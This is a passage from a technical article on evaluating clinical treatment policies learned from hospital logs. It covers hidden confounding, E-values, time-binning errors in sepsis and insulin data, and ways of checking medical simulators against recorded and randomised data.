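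It is harder to tell when an omitted cause affects only one decision. Namkoong and colleagues make a reasonable case that this is true of the decision to give the first antibiotics for sepsis. An emergency doctor told them that unrecorded conditions often influence that decision. Undiagnosed heart failure, for example, can delay the diagnosis of sepsis. They assume that the intensive-care team then follows protocols based on recorded measurements. This would be a poor assumption for vasopressors, which doctors adjust many times while looking at the patient. The method can't solve the optimisation problem that arises when even a few decisions, say two to five, are affected.

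Rawat describes later methods that allow a hidden cause at every step. They avoid the explosion by assuming that the cause is unrelated to the patient's earlier history once the current recorded state is known. That assumption might hold for a nurse's momentary distraction, but not for undiagnosed heart failure, which lasts for the whole stay and affects one decision after another.

### Choosing the limit

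We can't determine the right value of Γ from the log, because the two hospitals have the same log but need values of 81 and 1. Namkoong and colleagues recommend asking the people who made the decisions, and reporting the value at which the conclusion would change so that readers can judge whether a hidden cause that strong is plausible. Rawat's 2026 survey likewise treats the result as a measure of how fast a recommendation changes as the allowance for hidden bias grows.

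An analyst can roughly gauge how much an unrecorded cause might matter by leaving out a recorded one. Suppose removing blood pressure from the records changes patients' estimated odds of treatment by up to a factor of 3. An analyst who assumes that everything unrecorded changes those odds by at most a factor of 1.5 is then assuming that it matters much less than blood pressure. That may be true in a hospital that records nearly everything, but this comparison can't confirm it.

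Researchers often choose small limits. Rawat reports that Bruns-Smith used values between 1.4 and 2.5 on the MIMIC-III sepsis records, and that the resulting cautious policy relied less on fluids and more on vasopressors. Those values limit the ratio between a doctor's true odds and the odds estimated from the record, while Γ limits the ratio between two patients' odds, so the two aren't directly comparable. A limit of 2.5 on Bruns-Smith's scale allows two patients' odds to differ by a factor of up to 6.25.

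Extra data can sometimes replace the limit. One approach uses noisy signs of the hidden cause, such as earlier and current clinical observations that partly reflect whether a patient has diabetes. Rawat describes a simulated sepsis test by Bennett and Kallus in which this approach ranked policies correctly in 82% to 100% of test cases where ordinary estimators failed. Another uses something that affects the outcome only through treatment. For newborns, that might be the travel time to a specialist hospital, which influences who gets intensive care. But if families who live far away are also poorer or less healthy, comparing newborns by travel time no longer isolates the effect of intensive care. Both approaches need their own causal assumptions, which the log can't fully check either.

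### Causes that are in the log but not in use

A related mistake is to delete variables from the log before evaluating a policy because the finished policy won't have them. This creates a hidden cause where there was none. A hospital's log, for example, may contain laboratory results, doctors' notes or a patient's income that the policy can't use for practical, legal or ethical reasons. *Reinforcement Learning Under Runtime Confounding* (Kim, Santacatterina and colleagues, 2026) shows why the evaluation should still use them.

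The two parts of a patient's weight need different information. The target policy's probability can depend only on what the policy will see, but the doctors' probability should depend on everything that influenced them. If $x_t$ is the part of the patient's history that the policy will see and $h_t$ is the full recorded history, the ratio at each step is

$$\frac{\pi_e(a_t \mid x_t)}{\pi_b(a_t \mid h_t)}$$

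In the first hospital, doctors can follow a policy of treating everyone without knowing who is severely ill. But an analyst evaluating that policy has to keep severity in the denominator to get the right answer, 72.5%. Leaving it out gives 54.5%.

Kim and colleagues tested their method on 8,000 simulated cases with five decisions each. The policy could use 20 variables, and three others appeared only in the log. The method that deleted those three learned worse policies as their influence on the logged decisions grew. Its 95% confidence intervals also contained the true value far less than 95% of the time. The method that kept the three variables for estimation did nearly as well as one whose policy could use all the variables.

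In a simulator of Alzheimer's disease, however, Kim and colleagues withheld a cognitive test score, four biological measurements and the disease subtype, and policies learned with and without the correction performed about equally well. Adding the subtype to the policy's inputs clearly improved it, while adding the other five variables helped very little. Evaluating a policy correctly does not make up for the information it lacks.

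### Vasopressin in septic shock

Studies of real patients usually rely on simpler checks than these ranges. *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025), known as the OVISS study, used several such checks. Doctors usually treat septic shock with the vasopressor norepinephrine first and may then add a second one, vasopressin, but it is unclear when they should add it.

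The study used records of 14,453 patients from 232 American hospitals. The researchers used data from 3,608 Californian patients to learn a rule for deciding each hour whether to start vasopressin. They tested it mainly on 10,217 patients from other hospitals. The rule would have given vasopressin to 87% of those patients, compared with the 31% who received it, and would usually have started it when the norepinephrine dose was lower.

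Weighted importance sampling estimated that the rule would do better than the doctors. A second analysis compared hours when the doctors' action matched the rule with hours when it did not, adjusting for recorded differences between patients. Matching the rule was associated with lower odds of dying in hospital (odds ratio 0.81, 95% interval 0.73 to 0.91).

Kalimouttou and colleagues reported an E-value of 1.46 for this result. An E-value is the smallest strength at which a hidden cause could explain away an association completely, if it were equally strongly related to the treatment and the outcome. The formula uses a ratio of risks, $RR$, written so that it is above 1. Death was common in these patients, so a standard approximation takes the square root of the odds ratio, which gives 0.9, or 1.11 when turned round. Then

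$$E = RR + \sqrt{RR\,(RR-1)} = 1.11 + \sqrt{1.11 \times 0.11} \approx 1.46$$

The apparent benefit could disappear if some unrecorded problem were 1.46 times as common when doctors departed from the rule and made death 1.46 times as likely. The paper instead describes a cause that increases both agreement with the rule and deaths, but such a cause would hide a benefit rather than create one. Applying the formula to the weaker end of the interval, 0.91, gives only 1.27, so an unrecorded problem with both ratios at 1.27 would be enough to make the result statistically insignificant.

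These figures are low compared with those for the first hospital, where severity was nine times as common among treated patients and made death at least seven times as likely. OVISS adjusted for many signs of severity, including blood pressure, lactate and a score for organ failure, so a hidden cause would need to have an effect that these signs don't already account for. But the records did not include the source of the infection or how soon doctors brought it under control. The Bottom Line's *OVISS*, a critical appraisal on a website that reviews intensive-care research, lists other missing measurements: heart ultrasound findings, the response to fluids and capillary refill time (how quickly colour returns to skin after pressure). One of these could plausibly have an effect of the required size.

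The E-value also describes a single treatment and a single outcome, but the rule makes a decision every hour for up to five days. A small influence on each decision can add up to a large bias, as the example of the useless treatment showed.

Kalimouttou and colleagues also used negative controls, which are comparisons that should show no effect if the analysis is sound. The first tested whether agreement with the rule was associated with dying in an odd-numbered time block rather than an even-numbered one, and found no significant association (odds ratio 1.17, interval 0.94 to 1.44). This test can expose some errors in how the analysis handles time, but it can't detect confounding by severity, because sicker patients are more likely to die but not more likely to die in an odd-numbered block than in an even-numbered one.

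The second control replaced the learned rule with one that starts vasopressin in every patient two hours after shock begins. Agreement with that rule had no significant association with death either (1.10, interval 0.94 to 1.30). This is a better test, since unrecorded severity could affect whether doctors follow such a rule. But the rule is a strange choice for a control, which should have no effect on death. The learned rule gives vasopressin to 87% of patients, typically four hours after shock begins, and if early vasopressin saves lives, giving it to everyone at two hours might well save some too. The result therefore either casts some doubt on early vasopressin or means that the benefit depends heavily on choosing the right hour for each patient.

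The main result also depended on choices in the analysis. When the researchers discounted later rewards more heavily, at 0.95 per hour instead of 0.99, the odds ratio moved to 0.91 and its interval included 1. The association was also no longer significant with two-hour steps, or with equal weights for the parts of the reward. A large, real benefit should probably hold up better under such changes, though these results don't prove confounding.

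Another result looks too good. Agreement with the rule was associated with less than half the odds of needing a machine to do the kidneys' work (odds ratio 0.47, interval 0.46 to 0.49). The Bottom Line notes that earlier randomised trials of vasopressin found no significant reduction in deaths and little improvement in kidney problems. Those trials can't refute the rule because they didn't test it, but they give reason to suspect that doctors tended to agree with the rule in patients who were already doing better.

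The Bottom Line also raises objections that don't involve hidden causes. The learning method could recommend vasopressin where no doctor had started it, without penalty. The reward gave one point per hour of survival and subtracted 20 for a death, so ignoring its smaller terms, a patient who left intensive care after 24 hours scored the same as one who died there after 44. Even so, the appraisal supports testing such a system on real patients with a doctor checking its decisions, and Kalimouttou and colleagues say that bedside use would first need randomised trials. OVISS is a reasonable argument for a trial of earlier vasopressin, but a poor basis for claiming that more than half of these patients could safely receive a drug that their doctors chose not to give.

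### When severity gets into the reward

A high E-value can be misleading too. Rhee (2026), in *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*, used data from 44,894 patients in a Korean registry to learn policies for choosing among six drug combinations after a stroke, most of them aimed at preventing further clots. The reward depended mainly on disability after three months, measured from 0 (no symptoms) to 6 (death), with a penalty if the patient got markedly worse in the first three days.

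The learned policy's estimated gain over the doctors fell from 0.0101 to 0.0025 when Rhee changed the reward to measure how much better or worse each patient did than predicted. The predictions came from another model, which Rhee trained to predict each patient's disability from facts known before treatment. The original estimate, from fitted Q evaluation, had a p-value of 0.0002 and an E-value of 18.37, so by the usual standards it looked solid and too strong for any plausible hidden cause to explain. The new estimate, after the same correction for early worsening, had a p-value of 0.291.

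In theory, subtracting a prediction like this should not change the difference between the two policies' values. The prediction depends only on the patient's condition on arrival, which is the same under both policies, so it cancels out. But the gain mostly vanished, which suggests that the fitted models had treated effects of severity as effects of treatment, even though the records included severity.

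The three-month comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of the correction, because the corrected reward also dropped an extra penalty for death and a bonus for very good recovery. In Rhee's one-year analysis of 35,744 patients, the two rewards differ only in the prediction subtracted, and the gain fell from 0.0133 to −0.0004. The correction may also remove some real benefit, up to 27% by Rhee's estimate, but that is far too little to explain the drop.

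The original gain of 0.0101 was only about 6% of a point on the disability scale, since one point is worth 0.167 in the reward. Its E-value of 18.37 was so high mainly because Rhee's conversion to a risk ratio depends on the gain divided by its standard error. With that method, even a trivial gain gets a high E-value if the estimate is precise enough, so 18.37 can't be compared with the 1.46 in OVISS.

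A conventional E-value would not have revealed this problem either, because it relies on the assumption that the analysis has properly handled everything in the log. Rhee's correction is an easy way to test that assumption when the reward is a patient's outcome. But it can subtract only what the recorded facts predict, so it would not have helped the analyst at the first hospital, where nobody recorded severity.

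## Can errors in processing the log go unseen?

Even when a hospital records a cause correctly, an analyst can lose it while preparing the data. This happens easily with the timing of events, because most learning methods need much tidier records than hospitals keep.

### Turning a chart into rows

Nurses and monitors record events at irregular times. A patient's log may show blood pressure readings at 08:30 and 09:00 and a vasopressor started at 09:10. Most learning methods use equal time steps, each with one state and one action. Analysts therefore bin the data by dividing the stay into windows, averaging the measurements in each window and combining the doses. *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (Sun and Tang, 2025) credits the AI Clinician with making four-hour windows standard for sepsis.

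Resampling is common well beyond sepsis. Frost, Vaidya and Harris (2026), in *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning*, reviewed 50 studies of policies learned from health records and found that 43 resampled the data into regular intervals. Of the other seven, three already had regular data, three treated unevenly spaced visits as equal steps, and only one modelled the real gaps.

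A four-hour window is reasonable for a white blood cell count, which changes slowly, but it can hide a sudden fall in blood pressure and the response to it. Jeter and colleagues warned that the resulting row could show a vasopressor given to a patient with normal blood pressure, so a policy could learn to give the drug to patients who don't need it.

Suppose a patient's readings between 08:00 and 12:00 are 75, 50, 72, 78 and 80 mmHg, and a nurse starts the vasopressor just after the reading of 50. The average for this window is 71, above the target of 65, and the averages for the windows before and after are 76 and 80. An analyst can pair states with doses in two ways, and both are misleading.

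| | Pressure before the dose | Pressure after the dose |
|---|---|---|
| What happened | 50 | 72, then rising |
| State and dose from the same window | 71 | 80 |
| State from the window before the dose | 76 | 71 |

### When the state already contains the treatment

With same-window pairing, the state of 71 includes three readings taken after the drug had started to work, an error called look-ahead bias. Most of the drug's benefit is then counted in the "before" value, so a rise of 22 mmHg within minutes looks like a rise of 9 mmHg over four hours.

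Doctors will also use the policy on patients who differ from those it learned from. A doctor might consult it at 09:05 about a patient whose pressure has just fallen to 50. The policy's advice for that pressure is based on patients in the binned log who were probably much sicker, because their pressure averaged 50 over four hours, often despite treatment.

Tang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Off by a beat*, reviewed published work on learned sepsis policies and found that about 80% of the papers, including some of their own, had paired states and actions wrongly. This led to overtreatment or undertreatment in nearly half of patient states. The example above could plausibly produce both, since vasopressors can look useful at normal pressure and useless at very low pressure. The paper's figures for deaths are simulated estimates of what such policies might do, not counts of patients harmed.

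Their remedy is to shift the action index by one step, so that each state is paired with the doses given in the next window. The change is easy to code, and the policy then learns only from information a doctor would have had when choosing the dose.

### What the shift leaves behind

The last row of the table shows the remaining problem. After the shift, the patient seems to have received a vasopressor when their pressure was 76, before it fell to 71, so the fall that prompted the treatment looks like its result.

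Frost and colleagues measured how often this happens in MIMIC-IV, the successor to the database used for the AI Clinician. Among 12,238 intensive-care patients on continuous insulin, they found 39,342 pairs in which a high glucose reading preceded an increase in insulin, with a median delay of 14 minutes, and 2,049 in which a low reading preceded a decrease or a stop, with a median delay of 8 minutes. When they binned the records using the shifted pairing, the reading and the response fell into the same window in over 70% of the pairs, so the reading appeared to follow the response.

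A rate that high is expected when staff respond quickly. If a reading is equally likely to come at any minute of a one-hour window, a response 14 minutes later falls into the same window 77% of the time. With a four-hour window, this happens 94% of the time. Shorter windows reduce the number of reversals, but with a 14-minute delay, a window could be no longer than 28 minutes if it were to avoid at least half of them.

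Schulam and Saria (2018) had already shown in *Discretizing Logged Interaction Data Biases Learning for Decision-Making* that binning can reverse an action's estimated effect. They simulated a system that behaves like a spring pushed at random, recorded about a fifth of its measurements, and made actions more likely when recent readings were low. They estimated the action's effect from the data, giving each model the correct value of every other parameter. When actions depended strongly on the readings, models that averaged 20 or 25 time steps together got the sign of the effect wrong. A continuous-time model, which kept the exact times, got it right.

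The bias disappeared when the actions no longer depended on the readings. Schulam and Saria therefore treat binning as a source of confounding, since averaging discards the readings that prompted the action and also predict the outcome. Averaging the measurements was enough to cause the error in their simulation, even though the models kept the exact timing of every action.

### Insulin policies tested in a known world

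With hospital records, nobody can check a learned policy against the truth, so Frost and colleagues used a diabetes simulator that stood in for the real world. Regulators accept this simulator in place of animal studies. It contained 30 virtual patients, and 18 of them were used for training. Each run lasted up to 48 hours, with decisions about the insulin rate at random intervals of 10 minutes to two hours.

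A policy trained by trial and error stood in for a competent but imperfect clinician and generated a log of 10 million steps. Frost and colleagues prepared this log in three ways. The raw version kept the real decision times. The interpolated version treated a dose held for an hour as six separate ten-minute decisions. The binned version averaged readings and doses over two or four hours, using the shifted pairing. The team trained policies on each version with three learning methods, then ran the policies in the simulator on patients not used in training.

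The two methods that try to improve on the logged decisions did so substantially when trained on the raw log. When the data was grouped into four-hour bins, every method produced policies worse than the simulated clinician, and up to 60% worse than policies trained on the raw log. Even the third method, which only imitates the logged decisions, produced policies that drove glucose below 0.6 or above 33.3 mmol/L in nearly every run after training on binned data, levels so extreme that the simulation stopped.

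Frost and colleagues also used the log to score the policies with fitted Q evaluation, which estimates future rewards by regression. On binned data, it predicted results 1.5 to 3 times as good as the simulated clinician's for policies that actually did the same or worse. This error occurred even though the team calculated the scores for the starting conditions of patients not used in training.

The interpolated log, by contrast, gave fairly accurate scores, although the policies trained on it were mostly no better than the simulated clinician. In *The hidden risks of temporal resampling in clinical reinforcement learning* (2026), an earlier version of the study, Frost and colleagues explain that a policy trained this way learns to adjust the dose every ten minutes, so a dose meant to be brief can do harm if the next chance to change it comes two hours later. Interpolation therefore taught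 the policies bad timing but kept the order of events, whereas binning created sequences that had never occurred, and the policies were then scored on them.

The experiment probably exaggerates some effects and leaves out others. The policies received only glucose, the insulin rate, the time of day and recent carbohydrate intake, whereas a hospital record has dozens of variables, some of which might partly make up for what averaging removes. Decisions also came at random times, but doctors act sooner when a patient gets worse, so the timing of their decisions carries information about the patient. Even with these differences, it isn't safe to assume that binned hospital data give accurate scores.

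The raw-data policies used a method that allows for unequal gaps. If a decision lasts for a time $\Delta t$, the method trains the policy's value estimate towards

$$r + \gamma^{\Delta t}\,V(s')$$

where $r$ is the reward collected during the gap, $\gamma$ discounts later rewards, and $V(s')$ is the estimated value of the state at the next decision. The ordinary method uses $\gamma$ whether the gap was ten minutes or two hours. Fatemi, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Semi-Markov Offline Reinforcement Learning for Healthcare*, compared the two approaches in test environments with irregular decision times, and only the methods that allowed for the gaps learned the best policy.

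### Would shorter windows do?

Sun and Tang made the most direct comparison of window lengths for sepsis, using 18,377 MIMIC-III stays. They divided the same patients' records into windows of one, two, four and eight hours, and paired each state with the treatment given in the next window. They learned policies from each version of the data and tested every policy on all four versions. Each policy's score was the estimated percentage of patients who would survive under it, and the doctors scored 94.09.

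In their results, policies learned from one- and two-hour windows did best overall, but only with a learning method that used a fixed model of the doctors' behaviour. On one-hour records, the one-hour policy from that method scored 95.8 (95% interval 93.5 to 97.9) and the eight-hour policy scored 93.3 (91.6 to 96.4), so the intervals overlapped. On four-hour records, all four policies scored between 94.4 and 94.9, and fitted Q evaluation gave all four identical scores.

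The agreement on four-hour records is partly a result of how the test was designed. A one-hour policy could choose a dose only at the start of each four-hour window, because the records contained nothing about the hours in between. Sun and Tang repeated that dose for the rest of the window, which removed the main advantage a one-hour policy could have.

Shorter windows also make reweighting harder, since each stay contains more decisions. Out of roughly 2,750 test stays, the one-hour policy had an effective sample size of 341 on eight-hour records but 48 on one-hour records. An analyst who chose the window by effective sample size would therefore tend to favour the longest one, which obscures the most detail about timing.

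These scores can't show which window is right, because they all come from off-policy evaluation on binned records. Sun and Tang make a good case that the choice of window matters and that researchers should stop using four hours by default. They also report that their learned policies' doses differed substantially from the doctors', despite the good scores.

### Why held-out records agree with the mistake

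Analysts normally guard against errors by testing on patients they kept out of training, but this can miss processing errors because the same program usually processes both groups' records. If the program reverses the order of a dose and a fall in blood pressure for the training patients, it does the same for the test patients.

A simulator fitted to records like the last row of the table would predict that pressure falls slightly after a vasopressor. Binned records from new patients would match the prediction. Frost and colleagues tested only methods that learn without a simulator, but a simulator fitted to the same rows would reproduce the same reversals. A second hospital's data wouldn't expose the error either if the analyst prepared them the same way.

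Lee, Zou and Kosorok (2026), in *What a Data Release Must Preserve for Off-Policy Evaluation*, work out exactly when lost detail matters for a single decision. Let $h$ be the full history before the decision. The processed log determines the target policy's value if and only if the importance-sampling ratio

$$\frac{\pi_e(a \mid h)}{\pi_b(a \mid h)}$$

is the same, for each action the target policy might take, across all the histories that processing has merged into one record. Suppose two patients both have an average pressure of 71, but one was stable and the other had fallen to 50. If doctors were much more likely to treat the second, a policy of treating everyone has a different ratio for each patient, and no number of extra records will determine its value.

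The condition also shows that an analyst doesn't have to keep everything. Lee and colleagues used data from HeartSteps, a study of suggestions for physical activity, and asked whether a person had taken fewer than 150 steps in the previous 40 minutes, a threshold used in a later version of the study. When they grouped the minute-by-minute counts into bins, the answer was typically unclear at 6.6% of 6,590 time points with 5-minute bins and at 48.9% with 30-minute bins. Adding back one number, the recorded 40-minute total, resolved every case. For a sepsis log, the lowest pressure before each dose might be similarly useful to keep, although a doctor's decision usually depends on more than one threshold.

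### Checks that can find the error

The most direct check is to use the raw event times to count the rows in which the latest measurement in the state came after the dose began. An analyst can find the reversals that remain after the shift by counting how often a prompt and its response share a window, as Frost and colleagues did. An analyst can also replay the raw record in order and give the policy only entries made before each decision. If the policy's recommendations differ greatly from those it makes on the binned data, the binning has probably changed the problem.

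These checks depend on accurate timestamps. In the HeartSteps data, counting back from the exact recorded time instead of the start of that minute changed whether the 150-step threshold was met at 86 time points, or 1.3%. Charting a dose several minutes late could matter more when the drug acts almost immediately.

A second team can expose mistakes the first team overlooked by writing its own pipeline, starting from the raw records. The new pipeline might start the windows an hour later, use a different window length or keep the lowest reading as well as the average. If the results change a lot, at least one version is wrong or the log can't support the conclusion. Agreement is weaker evidence, especially if both teams follow the same convention or reuse the same public code. About 80% of the reviewed sepsis papers made the same kind of pairing error, so two independent teams could easily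 both make it.

Doctors can sometimes spot the consequences of processing errors without inspecting the code. *Trajectory Inspection* (Ji, Oberst and colleagues, 2020) compared simulated courses of sepsis treatment with what had happened to the same patients in hospital. It found that the model was biased towards discharge and predicted that some patients would be discharged while still on vasopressors, which is clinically implausible. This kind of review doesn't identify the cause of a fault. The doctor also needs the original chart, as in Oberst and Sontag's example, because the binned version may show a stable morning with a pressure of 71 even if the patient was unstable.

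An environment not derived from the log can test the whole procedure. The analyst uses it to generate records for which each policy's true result is known, passes them through the same processing code, and checks whether the estimated result is close to the true one. Frost and colleagues ran a test of this kind, and four-hour binning failed it badly. The environment must also reproduce the timing of real care. A procedure could pass when decisions come at random, as they did in that experiment, and still fail on hospital records in which doctors act fastest for the sickest patients.

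## Can recorded data prove a simulator right?

An analyst who has processed every record correctly still has to show that the simulator predicts what treatments do. Cornish, Taufiq and their co-authors studied this problem for digital twins, simulators meant to predict how a real process would respond to different actions. They concluded that records can prove a simulator wrong, but can't prove it right without assumptions that the records don't support.

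### The standard

Let $x_0$ be the readings a patient starts with and $a_{1:T}$ a sequence of $T$ treatments. Write $X_{1:T}(a_{1:T})$ for the course the patient would follow if doctors gave exactly those treatments, and $\hat X_{1:T}(x_0, a_{1:T})$ for the course the simulator produces. Cornish and colleagues call the simulator interventionally correct if

$$P\bigl(\hat X_{1:T}(x_0,a_{1:T}) \in B\bigr) = P\bigl(X_{1:T}(a_{1:T}) \in B \mid X_0 = x_0\bigr)$$

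for every set $B$ of possible courses, every sequence of treatments and every starting point that can occur. In other words, among patients who start alike, each course must turn up as often in the simulator as it would if doctors imposed the treatments.

The simulator only has to predict how many patients would die, not which ones. With enough runs, that is sufficient to judge any policy that picks each dose from the readings so far. The definition is stricter than most users need, because a simulator fails it by being wrong about any sequence of doses, even one that neither the doctors nor the target policy would ever give.

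### Why a log can't certify a simulator

If some patients did not receive a given sequence of treatments, the log does not record how they would have fared under it. Perhaps all of them would have died, or perhaps some would have survived. The log would be the same either way, however many patients it covered, but no simulator can be right in both cases. In the earlier example of two imaginary hospitals, a simulator that predicts 84% survival without the drug is right for the hospital where doctors toss a coin to decide who gets it, but 24 percentage points too high for the one where they treat the sickest patients.

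Testing on held-out records from the same doctors doesn't help, and it can favour the worse simulator. Cornish and colleagues describe a fleet of cars in which hard braking works well with new brake pads but causes a skid with old ones. Drivers avoid braking hard on old pads, but the log doesn't include pad age. In the log, hard braking therefore nearly always stops the car. A simulator in which hard braking always works will match new records from the fleet better than one that correctly includes the skids.

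Certification becomes possible in principle if the analyst can assume there is no hidden confounder. Cornish and colleagues prove that this assumption holds whenever the recorded history and the action completely determine what happens next. That condition may be realistic for some low-level physics or engineering, but not for a patient with sepsis.

### What the log can rule out

The missing outcomes can't be better than everyone surviving or worse than everyone dying. The economist Charles Manski used this fact in 1990 to put limits, now known as Manski bounds, on the effects of actions.

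In the log that both hospitals share, 840 of the 1,000 untreated patients survived. Nobody knows how the 1,000 treated patients would have done without the drug. Survival under a policy of never treating would be 42% (840 of 2,000) if all of them had died, and 92% (1,840 of 2,000) if all had lived. The true rate must lie between these figures, whatever the doctors knew and however they chose whom to treat.

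A simulator that predicts 95% survival without the drug is therefore wrong at both hospitals, and the log is enough to reject it. The log is not enough to reject a simulator that predicts 84% or one that predicts 45%, although the true rate at the first hospital is 60%.

The gap between the limits equals the share of patients who did not receive the treatment, which here is half. For a sequence of 13 doses that only 1% of patients received, the limits are 99 percentage points apart, so almost any prediction passes.

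### Following patients until the doctors depart

The limits can be much closer together for patients whose condition made doctors likely to choose the treatments. But a patient's condition partly depends on earlier treatment, so such groups are hard to define. Suppose an analyst wants to check a prediction about patients who go untreated for two hours and have normal blood pressure after the first hour. If doctors treated a patient in the first hour, nobody knows what that patient's blood pressure would have been without treatment, so nobody knows whether the patient belongs in the group.

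Cornish and colleagues solve this by following each patient until the doctors depart from the sequence, and keeping everyone who fits the description up to that point. Suppose doctors leave 900 of 1,000 patients untreated in the first hour, 300 of those 900 then have normal pressure, and 270 of those 300 also go untreated in the second hour. The analyst keeps the 300 and the 100 who were treated in the first hour, and knows the relevant outcome for 270 of these 400. If pressure stayed normal in 216 of the 270, the true proportion lies between 216/400 (54%) and 346/400 (86.5%), depending on the 130 unknown outcomes.

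Some of the 100 probably don't belong in the group, but including them all can only widen the range, so it stays valid. In general, if the outcome lies between $y_{\text{lo}}$ and $y_{\text{up}}$, the limits $Q_{\text{lo}}$ and $Q_{\text{up}}$ on its average satisfy

$$\frac{Q_{\text{up}} - Q_{\text{lo}}}{y_{\text{up}} - y_{\text{lo}}} = 1 - P\bigl(A_{1:t} = a_{1:t} \mid X_{0:N} \in B_{0:N}\bigr)$$

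Here $A_{1:t}$ is what the doctors gave, $N$ is the last step at which it still matched the sequence, and $B_{0:N}$ describes the group up to that step. In the example, the right-hand side is 1 − 270/400, or 32.5%. If 420 of the original 1,000 patients went untreated for both hours, the ordinary limits for all patients would be 58 percentage points apart.

Cornish and colleagues prove that no method can narrow this range without further assumptions. They also show that the analyst has to work with groups, such as patients with pressure above the median, because the data generally provide no useful limits for an exact value of a continuous measurement.

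The statistical test has to allow for chance variation in both the log and the simulation. It starts each simulated patient from a real patient's initial readings and uses each real patient at most once per sequence. Hoeffding's inequality then gives a margin of error for the simulator's average and another for the limit from the log. The test rejects the simulator only if its average is outside the limit by more than the sum of the two margins.

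This makes the test conservative. With 2,000 records and 2,000 simulated patients, each margin in the two-hospital example is about 3 points, so the test would not reject the simulator that predicts 95%. With 20,000 of each, the margins are about 1 point and the test rejects it.

### Pulse and the sepsis patients

Cornish and colleagues applied the test to the Pulse Physiology Engine, an open-source simulator of the human body, using data from 11,677 sepsis patients in MIMIC-III. The test covered the first four hours of intensive care in hourly steps, with 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor doses like those of the AI Clinician. They chose what to test using 5% of the patients and ran the tests on the rest, so they couldn't pick comparisons that happened to look bad for Pulse.

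Each comparison covered one measurement, one sequence of treatments and one group of patients, defined by sex, age and whether the measurement was above or below its median. Each of the 721 comparisons had two hypotheses, that Pulse's average was not too low and that it was not too high. The researchers tested these 1,442 hypotheses against 26,115 simulated courses. They used Holm's method, a correction for multiple testing, to keep the chance of any false rejection below 5%.

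The test rejected 85 hypotheses, each from a different comparison, because an average can't be both too high and too low. Pulse therefore failed 85 of the 721 comparisons, or about 12%, across nine measurements.

| Measurement | Hypotheses tested | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Chloride in the blood | 94 | 24 |
| Sodium in the blood | 94 | 21 |
| Potassium in the blood | 94 | 13 |
| Skin temperature | 86 | 10 |
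| Calcium in the blood | 88 | 5 |
| Glucose in the blood | 96 | 5 |
| Carbon dioxide pressure in the arteries | 70 | 3 |
| Bicarbonate in the blood | 90 | 2 |
| Systolic blood pressure | 154 | 2 |

Pulse's values for chloride and skin temperature were consistently too low, and its values for sodium and glucose were consistently too high. Tests using Manski's original limits, which ignore how patients developed after the start, rejected only 22 of 690 hypotheses. Computing the margins less strictly, by resampling the data, raised the number of rejections under the new limits from 85 to 281.

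These results are useful to Pulse's developers, but they reveal less about its response to treatment than the number of rejections suggests. The version tested lets a user set only seven starting values (age, sex, weight, heart rate, breathing rate, and systolic and diastolic pressure) and starts everything else at a default. Of the 85 rejections, 83 concern measurements that start at a default, so many may have occurred because Pulse began with a healthier patient than the real one, not because it got a drug's effect wrong. Pulse also gave the median dose in each band, while real doses in the top bands had no upper limit.

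The measurements that passed don't deserve much confidence either. Mean blood pressure matters a great deal for a vasopressor policy, and the test rejected none of the 92 hypotheses about it. But before averaging, the researchers raised the lowest values to the 20th percentile of comparable recorded values and lowered the highest to the 80th. Two simulators that differ only in how far pressure falls in the worst cases would therefore get the same result. To study safety, an analyst could instead use a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether pressure falls below 50 mmHg, which the method also allows.

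How close a simulator's average looks to the recorded average is also a poor guide to whether the simulator will pass the test. In one of the study's comparisons of bicarbonate levels, the test rejected Pulse even though its average was fairly close to that of the recorded patients who received the same treatments. In another, Pulse passed with an average that was further away. This can happen because the allowance for patients who received other treatments varies from one comparison to the next.

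### What randomised data add

If a drug is assigned at random, the untreated patients are on average like the treated ones, so their results estimate what would happen if nobody were treated. Suppose the first hospital randomly chose half of 200 patients to receive the drug. About 60 of the 100 untreated patients would survive, with a margin of error of roughly 10 points. This result would refute the simulator that predicts 84%, which the log could not do.

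The experiment doesn't have to be a formal trial. The tutoring software could occasionally choose at random between two suitable exercises and record the probability of each. A hospital could do the same, with proper consent, when its doctors are undecided between two doses.

Randomised data support conclusions only about the choices that were randomised and the kinds of people who took part. If a trial randomises only the first dose, later doses are still confounded. Randomising between even two options at each of 13 steps creates 8,192 sequences, so a trial of 200 patients would miss nearly all of them. Reweighting data from such a trial avoids hidden confounding, but the estimates still have the high variance that made reweighting fail on ordinary logs.

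The comparison also depends on which features of the results an analyst chooses. *Equilibrium Causal Digital Twins* (Dadgostari and Nazemi, 2026) gives two distributions with the same average and variance. The chance of a value more than two standard deviations above the average is 2.3% in one and 5.0% in the other. A simulator could therefore match the average and spread of blood pressure in a trial and still be wrong by about a factor of two on how often blood pressure becomes dangerous.

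Even a perfect trial cannot prove some claims. At the first hospital, 72.5% of patients would survive if everyone were treated and 60% if no one were. The 27.5% who die on the drug might all have died anyway, or the drug might have killed every one of them while saving others. The share of patients killed by treatment could therefore be anything from 0 to 27.5%. A simulator that runs each virtual patient with and without the drug will produce a single figure for this share. *The Digital Twin Counterfactual Framework* (Laudy, 2026) explains that no data can confirm that figure, because nobody observes the same patient both with and without the drug.

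### Checking against a trial before extrapolating

Trials often leave out the people an analyst most wants to know about. A 2015 trial tested treatment based on the cancer drug carfilzomib in patients whose multiple myeloma had returned or resisted earlier treatment. No trial covered newly diagnosed patients until 2020, and analyses of one observational dataset reached conflicting conclusions about them.

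*Falsification before Extrapolation in Causal Effect Estimation* (Hussain, Shih and colleagues, 2022) proposes a way to use the existing trial. The analyst collects several observational estimates, each covering both the kind of patient the trial included and the kind it left out. For the patients the trial included, the analyst compares each estimate with the trial's results and drops any that differ by more than chance would explain. For the patients outside the trial, the analyst reports a range wide enough to contain the confidence interval of every remaining estimate. A fitted simulator's predicted effects could be among the estimates tested if the analyst can attach a valid margin of error to them.

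The range has to be wide because a trial can be too small to rule out a wrong estimate. The guarantee also rests on a strong assumption, that at least one candidate is right for both kinds of patient. If every candidate omits a cause that matters only in newly diagnosed patients, they can all pass and still be wrong about those patients.

Hussain and colleagues tested the method on the Women's Health Initiative, which ran a randomised trial and an observational study of hormone therapy side by side. They made biased copies of the observational study by removing selected participants, hid the trial's results for some groups of women, and tried to recover those results. Across 1,184 such tasks, the method kept the unaltered study 99% of the time. The method's nominal 95% intervals contained the hidden trial estimate in 45% of tasks, compared with 3% for a standard meta-analysis of all the studies.

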